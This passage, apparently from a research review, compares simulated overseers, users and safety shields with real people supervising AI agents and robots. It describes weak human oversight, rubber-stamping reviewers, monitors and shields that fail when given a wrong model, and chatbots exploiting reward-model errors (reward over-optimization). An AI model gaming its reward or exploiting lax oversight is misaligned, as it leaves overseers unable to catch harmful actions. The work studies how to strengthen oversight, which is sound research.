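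One common type of simulated overseer steps in when the robot's current action is much worse than the best available one. To test this assumption, Teegavarapu and colleagues first trained a model that estimates the value V*(s) of any situation s, which is higher the closer the robot is to success. They found that the robot's individual actions were about equally good whether or not people stepped in. What differed was the robot's progress over the previous k steps:

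progress = V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ)

People tended to take over after this value had stopped rising or begun to fall. They were reacting to the robot's lack of progress, not to a single bad move.

The instructions may explain part of this. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If participants were told to do this, the study shows that people can follow the rule, but not that they would have chosen it themselves.

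The corrections were also far from perfect. After a corrective action, the robot needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal as after the best action. When people demonstrated the task without waiting for the robot to get into difficulty, it needed 1.91 times as many. About 30% of interventions left the robot further from its goal than before. These figures depend on the trained model's estimate of the best action, but the difference between corrections and demonstrations is large.

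The results come from robot arms, and overseers of software agents may behave differently. If they also watch for stalled progress, they will be poorly prepared to catch many harmful actions. A robot that keeps dropping a can is obviously failing, but an agent that clicks a button that appears to pay $20 and actually sends $2,000 to an attacker appears to be making progress.

### Three simulated overseers compared with people

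Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated overseer that follows the pattern they had found, stepping in with one probability if recent progress falls below a threshold and with another if it does not. They compared it with an overseer that reacts to single bad actions and one that steps in at random but as often as people did. They first tested how well each overseer predicted people's interventions in data they had set aside.

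| Simulated overseer | Share of its interventions that matched a person's | Share of people's interventions it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Reacts to single bad actions | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Steps in at random | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress-based overseer was the best of the three, but more than 80% of its interventions came when people had not intervened, so it poorly predicts what a person will do at a particular moment.

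It did much better at a task that matters more to developers, which is predicting which training method will work best with people. In a separate study, four people supervised robots trained with six different methods on two tasks, for a total of 48 runs. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked the methods by their final success rates and then repeated the comparison with each simulated overseer. They measured agreement between two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

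rₛ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's positions in the two rankings. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical. The progress-based overseer scored exactly 1, and the other two agreed less closely with the human ranking.

The choice of overseer could therefore change which method looked promising. Random interventions made HIL, which adds people's corrections to the robot's stored experience, look better. With real people, HIL did not learn the tasks in the available time. The overseer that reacted to single bad actions made HG-DAgger look better. HG-DAgger trains the robot to copy the corrections, which works less well when they are poor, as people's often were.

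Six methods can be ranked in 720 different orders, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But the human ranking comes from only four people, and two methods with similar success rates might switch ranks if others repeated the study. Swapping two adjacent methods would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.94. Teegavarapu and colleagues had also tuned the progress-based overseer to data from people doing similar tasks, so it might do less well in an unfamiliar setting.

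The researchers also varied the skill of the simulated person who made the corrections, from one who completed only about half of the tasks to one who always succeeded. With the perfect corrector, most methods learned well and the copying methods were competitive. With less skilled correctors, the methods differed more, and Q-OIL, the team's own method, performed best. A developer who tested only with a perfect corrector could have concluded that the choice of method hardly mattered.

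This way of building a simulated overseer is hard to transfer to AI agents. Calculating progress requires a model that can already estimate how close each situation is to success. Teegavarapu and colleagues could train one because their simulated tasks had clear goals and the robot could attempt them thousands of times. Nobody has such a model for an agent that is answering a week's email or restructuring a program.

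### People supervising agents on the web

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* compared people overseeing recordings of OpenAI's Operator with people working alone. The overseers avoided ten of the 16 kinds of manipulative web design more often than the people working alone, four equally often and two less often. The paper's text gives the number of improvements as 14, but its table shows ten. Only about 11 people oversaw each task, so one person could change a rate by about nine percentage points.

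These results also show how much a scripted approver could differ from real ones. When Operator worked without an overseer, it avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask its user about the other five. A script with the correct answers would have avoided all five every time. The human overseers avoided them an average of 54% of the time: 82% for confusingly worded questions, 80% for harmful default settings, 50% for forced disclosure of personal data, 33% for disguised information and 25% for unnecessary registration.

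Participants watched recordings and had to pause them themselves, which may have lowered these rates. They almost always examined an action if the agent explicitly asked them to, for example before it placed an order. Otherwise they tended to accept its choices.

Participants often avoided a manipulation without recognising it. Many stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This protected them, but they reported noticing manipulative designs slightly less often than when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent selected, not the alternatives. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made a choice.

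An overseer who stops a task at anything unexpected will also stop many harmless tasks. The study could not measure this false-alarm rate, because every website in it contained a manipulation. Some of the apparent benefit of oversight in its avoidance rates may therefore come from people who were simply quick to stop the agent.

### Fewer choices for the overseer

Developers sometimes try to help overseers by removing dangerous options. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people who monitored videos of a delivery drone in ten critical situations. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, a support system left all six actions available or greyed out the least suitable ones, so that four, two or one remained.

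A script that picked at random from the remaining actions would do better each time the system removed a wrong one. But people's accuracy did not differ significantly between six, four and two options, and improved only when a single option was left. This is probably because the system removed the worst options first, which few people would have chosen anyway.

In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever the participant did. Participants with only one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others. Faas and colleagues point out that this may defeat one purpose of human oversight, which is to make someone genuinely responsible for the outcome.

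The experiment used real overseers, but the researchers simulated the support system and made it perfectly accurate. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would notice if a fallible system removed the right action and left a wrong one. Participants rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2% of decisions. That is not encouraging, although rejecting everything would not have saved the drone.

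### How developers say they oversee their agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who regularly use programming agents at work. Twelve of them worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews show what experienced users say they do, but not how many mistakes they catch.

The developers described overseeing the agent by setting limits before giving it a task, planning the work with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. A scripted approver usually covers only the moment when the agent asks for permission. It leaves out the preparation that might prevent a harmful request from coming up, so it could make human oversight look less useful than it is.

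The developers also took shortcuts that a script does not. They found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the aim as efficient rather than perfect oversight, and they cite research on agents' repairs that passed all the tests but did not work. When the tests miss a fault, approval from a developer who relies on them adds nothing to the test result. An experiment that treats the tests and the reviewer as two separate checks would overestimate how many faults they catch together.

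*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which people and agents working together performed better than agents alone. But someone who is good at steering an agent through ordinary tasks may still overlook a rare harmful action or an attack.

### Fictional human oversight

An organisation can require a person to approve every action and still have very little control over its AI system. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer is officially in charge but cannot in practice make an independent judgement. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence or authority, or may have good reasons not to object. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, decided whether to allow each command but blocked few of the dangerous ones.

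Their article is a perspective piece with no new data, but it describes a problem that a scripted approver will always hide. A script has the correct answer, needs no time and is unaffected by the risk of annoying a manager. It produces the same good result whether the real reviewer would have ten minutes for each request or ten seconds. Monitor A in the earlier example flags about 1,010 of 10,000 commands. One reviewer handling all of them in an eight-hour day would have less than half a minute for each.

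Kasneci and Kasneci recommend testing whether reviewers can influence the outcome. They suggest recording how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they overrule the system or refer a case to someone else, and how many planted errors they detect. The approval rate alone is hard to interpret, because a reviewer who approves 99% of requests may be supervising an excellent agent or may have stopped reading. Planted errors can distinguish between the two, because the organisation knows the reviewer should have refused them.

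Researchers could measure how often human reviewers catch planted errors and use that rate in place of the one assumed for a scripted approver. If the true rate is about 80%, they need about 60 planted errors to estimate it to within ten percentage points. With one planted error in every hundred requests, that means reviewing about 6,000 requests, which a team could divide up. Planting errors more often would reduce the number of requests to review, but people are better at finding things that turn up frequently, so the measured rate would probably be too high for a system in which harmful actions are rare.

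## Simulated people in place of real ones

Planted errors are useful only to researchers who have real reviewers to test. Many have none, so they simulate people, increasingly with language models. The simulated overseer in *Q-OIL* reproduced only one feature of human behaviour, when people take over. A language model can produce a whole conversation, including complaints and thanks, which makes it tempting to treat its replies as evidence about people.

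### Teachers with programmed faults

An agent can learn a task from a person's preferences instead of a hand-written reward function. The person, called the teacher, watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. Software fits a reward function to many such choices, and the agent trains on that function. Researchers have often used an oracle as the teacher instead of a real person.

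Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, considered this unrealistic, because people make mistakes. They built a benchmark with six simulated teachers, five of which depart from perfection in one way each:

- the oracle always picks the clip with the higher total reward;
- the noisy teacher is less reliable the closer the two clips are;
- the mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time;
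- the skipping teacher refuses to compare two clips if neither shows the desired behaviour;
- the equal teacher declares a tie if the clips are about equally good;
- the short-sighted teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip, with each earlier step counting 10% less than the next.

The noisy teacher picks clip A over clip B with probability

P(A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two clips. If A is better by 2, the teacher picks it 88% of the time. If A is better by only 0.2, this falls to 55%, which is little better than tossing a coin. The mistaken teacher, by contrast, errs as often on easy comparisons as on hard ones.

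Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the oracle, the skipping teacher and the equal teacher, none of which gives wrong answers, but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken teachers. Lee and colleagues draw no separate conclusion about the short-sighted teacher.

On the four-legged robot, the skipping and equal teachers led to better results than the oracle did. Perhaps forcing a choice between two nearly identical clips trains the algorithm on a difference that hardly matters. The oracle lacked an option that the other teachers had, so its result was not an upper bound here.

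No people took part, and the researchers chose the 10% error rate instead of measuring it. The benchmark can show which kinds of fault an algorithm tolerates, but not how well it would learn from a real teacher. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps none of their simulated teachers matches a real person. Simulation let them change one thing at a time to isolate its effect, which would be impossible with people.

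### Simulated judges of a chatbot's answers

Developers train chatbots in a similar way. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the people with language models, which cut the cost of 1,000 comparisons from $300 to $6. They then checked whether experiments still came out the same way.

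AlpacaFarm first simulated human annotators using GPT-4 with a single prompt. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another human annotator. The simulation nearly matched a human annotator by this measure, but it failed to reproduce reward over-optimization, an important effect.

A reward model only approximates what people like. Early in training, answers that score higher are better. If training continues for too long, the chatbot starts to exploit the reward model's errors, so its scores keep rising while people like its answers less. Dubois and colleagues observed this rise and fall in answer quality with human annotators but not with GPT-4 alone, so a researcher relying on that simulation would have concluded that developers could safely train for much longer.

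GPT-4's choices were too consistent to stand in for those of human annotators. Dubois and colleagues therefore created 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts and reversed 25% of the choices at random, after which over-optimization of the reward model appeared in the simulation.

| Source of the comparisons | How often one judgement differed from the majority of three others | Over-optimization |
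|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 35% | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators with random reversals | 43% | Yes |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | 10% | No |

Dubois and colleagues hypothesize that inconsistent choices make the reward model less accurate, which gives the chatbot more errors to exploit. This fits a further test in which random reversals alone seemed to produce some over-optimization, though less than reversals combined with 13 annotators.

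The main check was whether the simulation ranked systems as people did, and the rank correlation was 0.98. This figure includes systems that Dubois and colleagues had not trained, such as GPT-4 and an untuned model, which differ so much in quality that almost any judge would order them correctly. Without them, the correlation was 0.94, which corresponds to one swapped pair among six models.

The sizes of the differences were much less reliable than the order. Simulated annotators preferred ChatGPT's answers to a reference model's 61.4% of the time, and preferred answers from the best model trained in the study to the reference model's 46.8% of the time. Human annotators put the two almost level, at 52.9% and 55.1%. The researchers had selected these 16 annotators from 34 applicants because they agreed with the researchers' own judgements more than 70% of the time.

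#### A test of the upper-bound argument

When people judged the results, a chatbot trained on human choices beat the reference model 55% of the time, and one trained on GPT-4's choices beat it 50% of the time. The chatbot trained on GPT-4's choices did worse even though GPT-4 judged more consistently than people and agreed with their majority about as often as a person did. A likely reason is that GPT-4's preferences were consistent but slightly different from those of the people who did the final judging.

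The chatbot trained on labels from the 13 noisy annotators won only 43% of the time, no better than the 44% it started with. So the simulation that best reproduced the human experiment was the worst substitute for human labels. Dubois and colleagues recommend the noisy annotators for comparing training methods, and a single consistent annotator for training a model that people will use.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

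Simulated users have a harder task than simulated annotators because they have to keep up a conversation. τ-bench is a widely used test of customer-service agents in which a language model plays the customer. The customer might want to return an air purifier or change a flight, and the agent has to follow the company's policies. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in 165 of these tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

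They combined six measurements into an index of how closely a simulator resembles people. Four describe behaviour:

- communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages;
- information pattern, such as how much the customer reveals at the start;
- clarification, such as hedging and asking questions;
- reaction to errors, such as frustration or a change of approach.

Each of the four is an average over several features. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

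D = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100.

The fifth measurement concerns outcomes. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculated how far the agent's success rate with the simulator differed from its success rate with people at each level. The average difference, weighted by the number of tasks, is the calibration error, ECE. The sixth, Eval, compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent in a survey afterwards. The index is the plain average:

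index = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared separate groups of participants with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. It did worst on communication style, where it scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4.

The index weights style and outcomes equally, so a high score does not always mean that a simulator predicts success well. GPT-4o had a lower calibration error than DeepSeek-V3.1 (0.096 against 0.119) but scored only 71.2 overall. Calibration error is the better starting point for a researcher who wants to know how often an agent succeeds.

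The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Most general-purpose models used as simulators inflated the agent's performance because they tended to volunteer complete information and stay cooperative when it made mistakes. In one task, a participant identified himself with just a name and a postcode and needed eight messages to arrange a return, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three.

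Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users instead pushed the agent's success below the level it reached with real users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, because they also scored low on the index. A simulator can therefore make an agent look worse without being more realistic.

They also tried to fix the problem with a better prompt, which told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its politeness moved closer to the human level, but its uncertainty rose past it. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

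The human benchmark also has weaknesses. Participants played customers and had no real purifier to return. An automatic judge also removed conversations in which participants had not played their role well enough. This excluded careless work, but may also have excluded some of the confused or uncooperative behaviour that makes real customers difficult, in which case the true gap is larger.

### Participants in four countries

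A simulator may also imitate some groups of people better than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. To select the tasks, they ran each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three at each possible success rate from 0% to 100%. Each participant played the customer in four tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent.

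Because of this design, the agent's average success with the simulated customer was exactly 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%. The two averages are close because large errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0%. The average error across the difficulty levels was 15.1 percentage points.

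Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may be chance, because the researchers chose these tasks after agents had failed them five times. An agent that completes a task 30% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about one-sixth of the time. But if the gap is partly real, failure with a cooperative simulated customer does not prove that an agent would fail with people.

The simulator was a worse guide to some Americans than to others:

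| American participants | Agent's success rate | Average error of the simulator (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The gap in success rates was widest among participants aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although the second group had only 22 people. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the simulator's average error was 18.9 points for India, 17.6 for Nigeria and 15.6 for Kenya, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. The agent's success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

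The choice of simulator mattered as well. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Two papers that used different simulators could report a difference this large and attribute it to their agents.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people to see who had caused each failure. With simulated customers, the agent alone was responsible in 48.9% of cases and the customer in 40.0%. With people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes and overlook the misunderstandings that cause most failures with people.

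### Simulated decisions about security and privacy

Some researchers have proposed simulated people as "crash dummies" for security tests. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this idea in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?* without recruiting anyone. They tested whether 12 language models could reproduce 30 results from 15 published studies of human participants. Four of the results concern attitudes, 11 concern behaviour, and 15 concern relationships, such as whether people who worry more about privacy also see more risk.

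On average, the models scored between 50 and 64 out of 100. For the behavioural tests, this is less impressive than it sounds. The score depends on a ratio r, which is the rate of a behaviour in the condition where people showed more of it, divided by the rate in the other condition:

- if r is at most 1, the score is 50 × r;
- if r is above 1, the score is 50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100), up to a maximum of 100.

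A simulation that shows no effect has a ratio of 1 and scores 50. The formula also omits the size of the human effect, so a simulation that greatly exaggerates the effect scores higher than one that matches it.

In one of the original studies, people disclosed more about themselves on a casual website than on a professional-looking one. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76 on this test when its instructions gave only a person's age, sex, education and income, meaning that disclosure was about 11 times as common on the casual site. When the instructions described a person's attitudes to the situation in detail, the same model scored 1. The simulated people now distrusted the casual quiz and trusted the professional survey, the reverse of what real people did.

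Some set-ups also reversed a result known as the control paradox. Brandimarte and colleagues had found that people disclosed more sensitive information when they had explicit control over which answers would be published. In these set-ups, simulated participants disclosed less when they had that control, which is the more intuitive result. A company that tested a new privacy setting on them could conclude that the setting protects users when it actually encourages them to reveal more.

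Larger models were not reliably better. GPT-4.1 had the lowest average score of the 12 models, below its two smaller versions, and letting GPT-5 reason for longer did not help. Li and colleagues suggest that capable models may be too rational to imitate decisions that people make quickly and with little attention. A prompt that told the models to weigh convenience, effort and risk as people do raised scores by 2.55 points on average, but it made the simulated attitudes less accurate. People tend to describe themselves in surveys as more careful than they are, and the prompt made the simulated answers less idealized.

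### Plausible replies and typical replies

A reply is plausible if a real person might give it. A set of replies is typical if each kind occurs about as often as it does among real people. A reader can judge whether a reply is plausible from its text, but checking whether a set of replies is typical requires data on what people actually do.

When an agent asks for permission to run a dangerous command, both "yes, go ahead" and "no, that would delete my files" are plausible answers. Experts who read the replies one at a time could therefore approve both a simulator that refuses 89% of such requests and one that refuses 14%. Anthropic's paid testers refused about 14%, so only the second simulator would be typical of that group.

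*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) is a case where a plausible simulated user is enough. In six of its 108 long computer tasks, the agent has to notice a problem and ask the user about it. In one, the agent is applying for a visa document that requires proof of $18,000, but the financial certificate on file shows only $12,000. The simulated user answers only from a fixed set of facts about the task. The benchmark tests whether the agent stops to ask and then uses the answer, so the answer has to be sensible and correct but doesn't have to be one that real users commonly give.

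Even if nearly all such replies were judged reasonable, that would not show that real people would reply the same way. A real applicant might tell the agent to submit the form anyway, promise to find another certificate and forget, or not see the question until the next day. To estimate how often agents with real users submit faulty applications, researchers would need to know how common each of these reactions is.

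### The case for simulators

Simulators are cheap and repeatable, and they allow conditions that nobody could impose on volunteers, such as the separate faults in B-Pref. The agent's success rate differed by 11 points between the two groups of American English speakers, so real people don't provide a single standard either.

Simulators are most useful for questions that don't depend on exact rates. If an agent stops following an instruction after two polite, well-organised messages, its developers have found a fault, whether or not real customers write that way. AlpacaFarm also suggests that a validated simulator can rank methods well, even if it gets the size of the differences wrong.

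Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using both simulators and people. Researchers would use simulators to compare many agents, then have people complete a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every domain, and report whether the agents' ranking stays the same. They warn that agreement among several simulators cannot replace this step, because simulators can share a bias, and most of those they tested were too cooperative.

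Better models may narrow the gap, and the simulators in these comparisons are older than the strongest models of late 2026. However, more capable models were not reliably more lifelike in either the customer-service study or the privacy study, so each new simulator still needs to be compared with real people.

### Checking the checks

Researchers have proposed many measures of how realistic a simulator is. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged a simulator to test whether such measures detect flaws. The simulated users, each based on a recorded session with a real user, worked with agents on projects such as web apps and games.

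They introduced ten faults, one at a time. Some faulty users favoured a particular agent, complained however good the work was, approved broken work, stopped too early, or revealed every requirement at the start. Others pursued a different goal, ignored the original user's constraints, wrote in a different style, switched language, or helped the agent fix its own errors. A set of measures passed the test for a fault if at least one of them reliably scored the faulty conversations lower than undamaged ones.

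Measures from two earlier projects, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, each detected six of the ten faults, and those from a third, VISTA, detected five. The behavioural part of the index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. This suggests that a simulator could score well for sounding human while making poor decisions. It does not invalidate the finding about success rates in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, which came from a direct comparison with people.

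No earlier set detected favouritism towards a particular agent, although this fault changed how the agents ranked. The more worrying result for oversight is that VISTA's best measure almost always gave a higher score to a group made up entirely of users who approved broken work than to a group of undamaged users.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built their own set of measures, which detected all ten faults. The measures work at three levels, checking whether simulated feedback ranks agents correctly, whether simulated users as a group behave like real ones, and whether each simulated user keeps the original person's goal, constraints and manner. The perfect score is less surprising because the researchers designed the faults around the same three levels. A set was also credited with detecting a fault if just one of its measures succeeded, and some successes were narrow. The best measure for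 detecting users who stopped too early ranked the undamaged conversation above the damaged one in 56% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

The new measures also worked less well on mixed groups. When every simulated user approved broken work, a measure of what users do in each message separated the faulty group perfectly from an undamaged one, but when only half did, none of the group-level measures did better than chance. Real reviewers are likely to be mixed in this way, with some reading carefully and others approving everything.

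The researchers applied their measures to six simulators using 351 real sessions. No simulator was best at all three levels. The one that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like the original users, so the right choice depends on the study's aim.

### Ordinary users and overseers

Most of this evidence is about ordinary users, not about people whose job is to catch an AI system's harmful actions.

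| Work | Simulated person | Comparison with people | Relevance to oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Teacher who compares clips | None | Indirect: feedback during training |
| Dubois and colleagues | Annotator who compares answers | Direct | Indirect: feedback during training |
| Zhou, Sun and colleagues | Customer | Direct | Ordinary users only |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Customer | Direct | Ordinary users only |
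| Li and colleagues | Person making privacy and security choices | With published results | Ordinary users, though some choices resemble approvals |
| Zhou, Hsu and colleagues | Person who commissions work from an agent | With recorded sessions | Partial: users accept or reject the work |

The findings about ordinary users do not even show which way a simulated overseer would err. Simulated customers objected less than real ones, which suggests that a simulated overseer would approve too much. In one airline task, a human participant repeatedly told the agent that it had the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different trip. But the simulated people in the privacy study often applied security rules more strictly than real people do, which suggests that a simulated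 overseer would refuse too much.

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulates oversight directly, with GPT-4.1 playing a human collaborator who can answer questions, comment on drafts, and approve or veto actions. The benchmark has 397 tasks in six domains, including retail, programming and negotiation. Five language models attempted the tasks as agents, both alone and with the simulated collaborator. On the 35 tasks built around an action that needs authorisation, the share of safe runs rose by an average of 26.9 percentage points when the collaborator was present.

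A run counts as safe if the agent carries out no protected action without approval. An agent working alone has nobody to ask, so its run is safe only if it leaves the protected action undone. The increase in the safety rate shows that agents often ask when they can, but it does not show that the collaborator approved the right actions, because a collaborator who approved everything could have produced the same rate.

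GPT-4.1 also judged the results and was one of the five agents. It gained more from the collaborator than any other agent did, with the share of tasks it completed rising by an average of 16.9 percentage points across the six domains. GPT-4.1 may be better at using advice, or it may be easier for a model to work with a copy of itself. To check for such effects, Wu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with three other models as the collaborator. Human reviewers checked whether a sample of the scenarios was realistic and workable.

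Neither check shows whether people would make the same decisions as GPT-4.1. Researchers could find out by giving human participants the 35 authorisation tasks, plus some requests that should be refused, and comparing which actions the participants and the model veto.

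## Shields and monitors that are given the right answer

Experiments can also give automatic safety mechanisms information that they would not have in use. A shield needs a model of its environment, and researchers who program the test environment can supply a perfect one. A monitor has to recognise danger, but in a test its warnings can come from the same code that scores the run. Part of the mechanism is then an oracle, even though no person is being simulated.

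### How to compute a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their method with a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second. Up to 1 litre flows out every second, whether the valve is open or closed. A learning agent operates the valve to save energy, but it isn't given the relationship between the heater's energy use and the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time to limit wear.

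The designer first writes these requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every moment" and X means "at the next moment". Three of the four requirements for the tank are:

G(level > 0)

G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The third means that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds. The fourth is the same rule for opening the valve.

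Next, the designer supplies a simplified model of the environment, called an abstraction. It can leave out the heater, which does not affect safety, but it must include every way the water level could change.

An algorithm then combines the rules and the model into a game, which has 602 states for the tank. The environment chooses how the water level changes, within the limits of the model, and the agent chooses the valve setting. The agent loses if it ever breaks a rule. The algorithm finds the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can keep to the rules forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if every possible result lies in that region.

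Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which can add up to 6 litres. From 93 litres the level can reach at most 99, but from 94 it could reach 100, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain during the three seconds after the valve closes.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield blocks an action only if allowing it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model, however well the agent behaved afterwards.

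They also prove that the agent will never break the rules, provided the model is correct. If the environment does something the model rules out, the agent automatically wins the game. This setup is sensible, because no strategy could win against an environment that might do anything, but the guarantee no longer holds from that point on. Suppose a faulty regulator lets in 3 litres a second. The shield would still permit the agent to open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank would overflow within three seconds.

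### A robot beside a pit

The tank's shield guards against everything that could happen, whereas a probabilistic shield permits any action whose risk does not exceed a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of disaster from s′. The sum covers all possible next states.

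A small grid shows how much depends on P. A robot has to get from the start to the goal:

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Dry | Dry | Dry |
| Start | Slippery | Slippery | Goal |
| Wall | Pit | Pit | Wall |

Whenever the robot tries to leave a slippery tile, it slides into the pit below with probability 0.10. All other moves work as intended. The shield's threshold is 0.05.

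Stepping from the start onto the first slippery tile has a risk of 0.10, because the robot must then leave that tile, even if only to retreat to the dry row. Continuing from the first slippery tile to the second has a risk of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19. Now suppose that the designer believes the slip probability is 0.02 and computes the shield from that:

| Move | Risk with the true slip probability (0.10) | Risk with the wrong one (0.02) |
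|---|---|---|
| Start to dry row | 0 | 0 |
| Start to first slippery tile | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| First slippery tile to second | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Second slippery tile to goal | 0.10 | 0.02 |

With the true probability, the shield blocks the first slippery tile, so the robot takes the dry row and arrives safely. With the wrong probability, every move appears to be within the threshold, so the shield allows the short route. The robot then falls into the pit on 19% of its trips, nearly four times the threshold, even though the algorithm runs correctly.

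A test would reveal the error only if its slip probability did not come from the designer's belief. If the simulator also used 0.02, the robot would fall on about 4% of its trips and the shield would appear to work.

Even with a correct model, a threshold for single moves does not limit the risk of a whole trip. Suppose the slip probability really is 0.04. The shield permits the first slippery tile, then blocks the second and sends the robot up to the dry row. From there, it permits a step down onto the second slippery tile. Each permitted move has a risk of at most 0.04, but the trip has a risk of 1 − 0.96² = 0.078. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove a general limit. If the agent starts in a safe state and always has at least one permitted action, the probability of disaster within n moves is at most

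1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

where λ is the threshold. For a threshold of 0.05 and 20 moves, this is 64%. The real risk is usually far lower, but a reader who sees a threshold of 5% should not assume that the system fails at most 5% of the time.

### When the test environment supplies the model

Many reinforcement learning researchers lack the expertise to write a model for a shield. Pranger and Könighofer's toolkit generates the model automatically from the definition of the test environment, for a family of grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving adversaries. They describe the model and the environment as "aligned by construction".

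In one of these worlds, an agent has to reach a goal without slipping into lava, and the slip probability is 0.1. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with shields at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, as well as agents without a shield, and averaged five runs of each. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agents also learned to do reasonably well but fell in throughout training.

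The shield had the exact slip probability in every run. The experiment therefore shows that the software computes and applies shields properly, and that an agent can learn its task while shielded. It does not test what happens when the model is wrong. That limit is reasonable for a toolkit meant to make shielding easier to use, and Pranger and Könighofer say that building a faithful model is still a formidable challenge elsewhere. Outside these grid worlds, users have to write both the model and a function that maps the agent's observations to the model's states. An error in either could invalidate the guarantee.

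Researchers with such a toolkit could test for this with little effort. They could compute a shield for a slip probability of 0.1, run it in worlds where the true value is 0.05, 0.2 or 0.3, and report how quickly the number of accidents rises.

### Shields that learn their model

Another option is to learn the model from experience. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) notes that a complete and accurate model is rarely available, and it used this approach in 24 slippery grid worlds. The agent started unrestricted. After every 1,000 episodes, the method built a model from all the agent's experience so far and computed a new shield from it.

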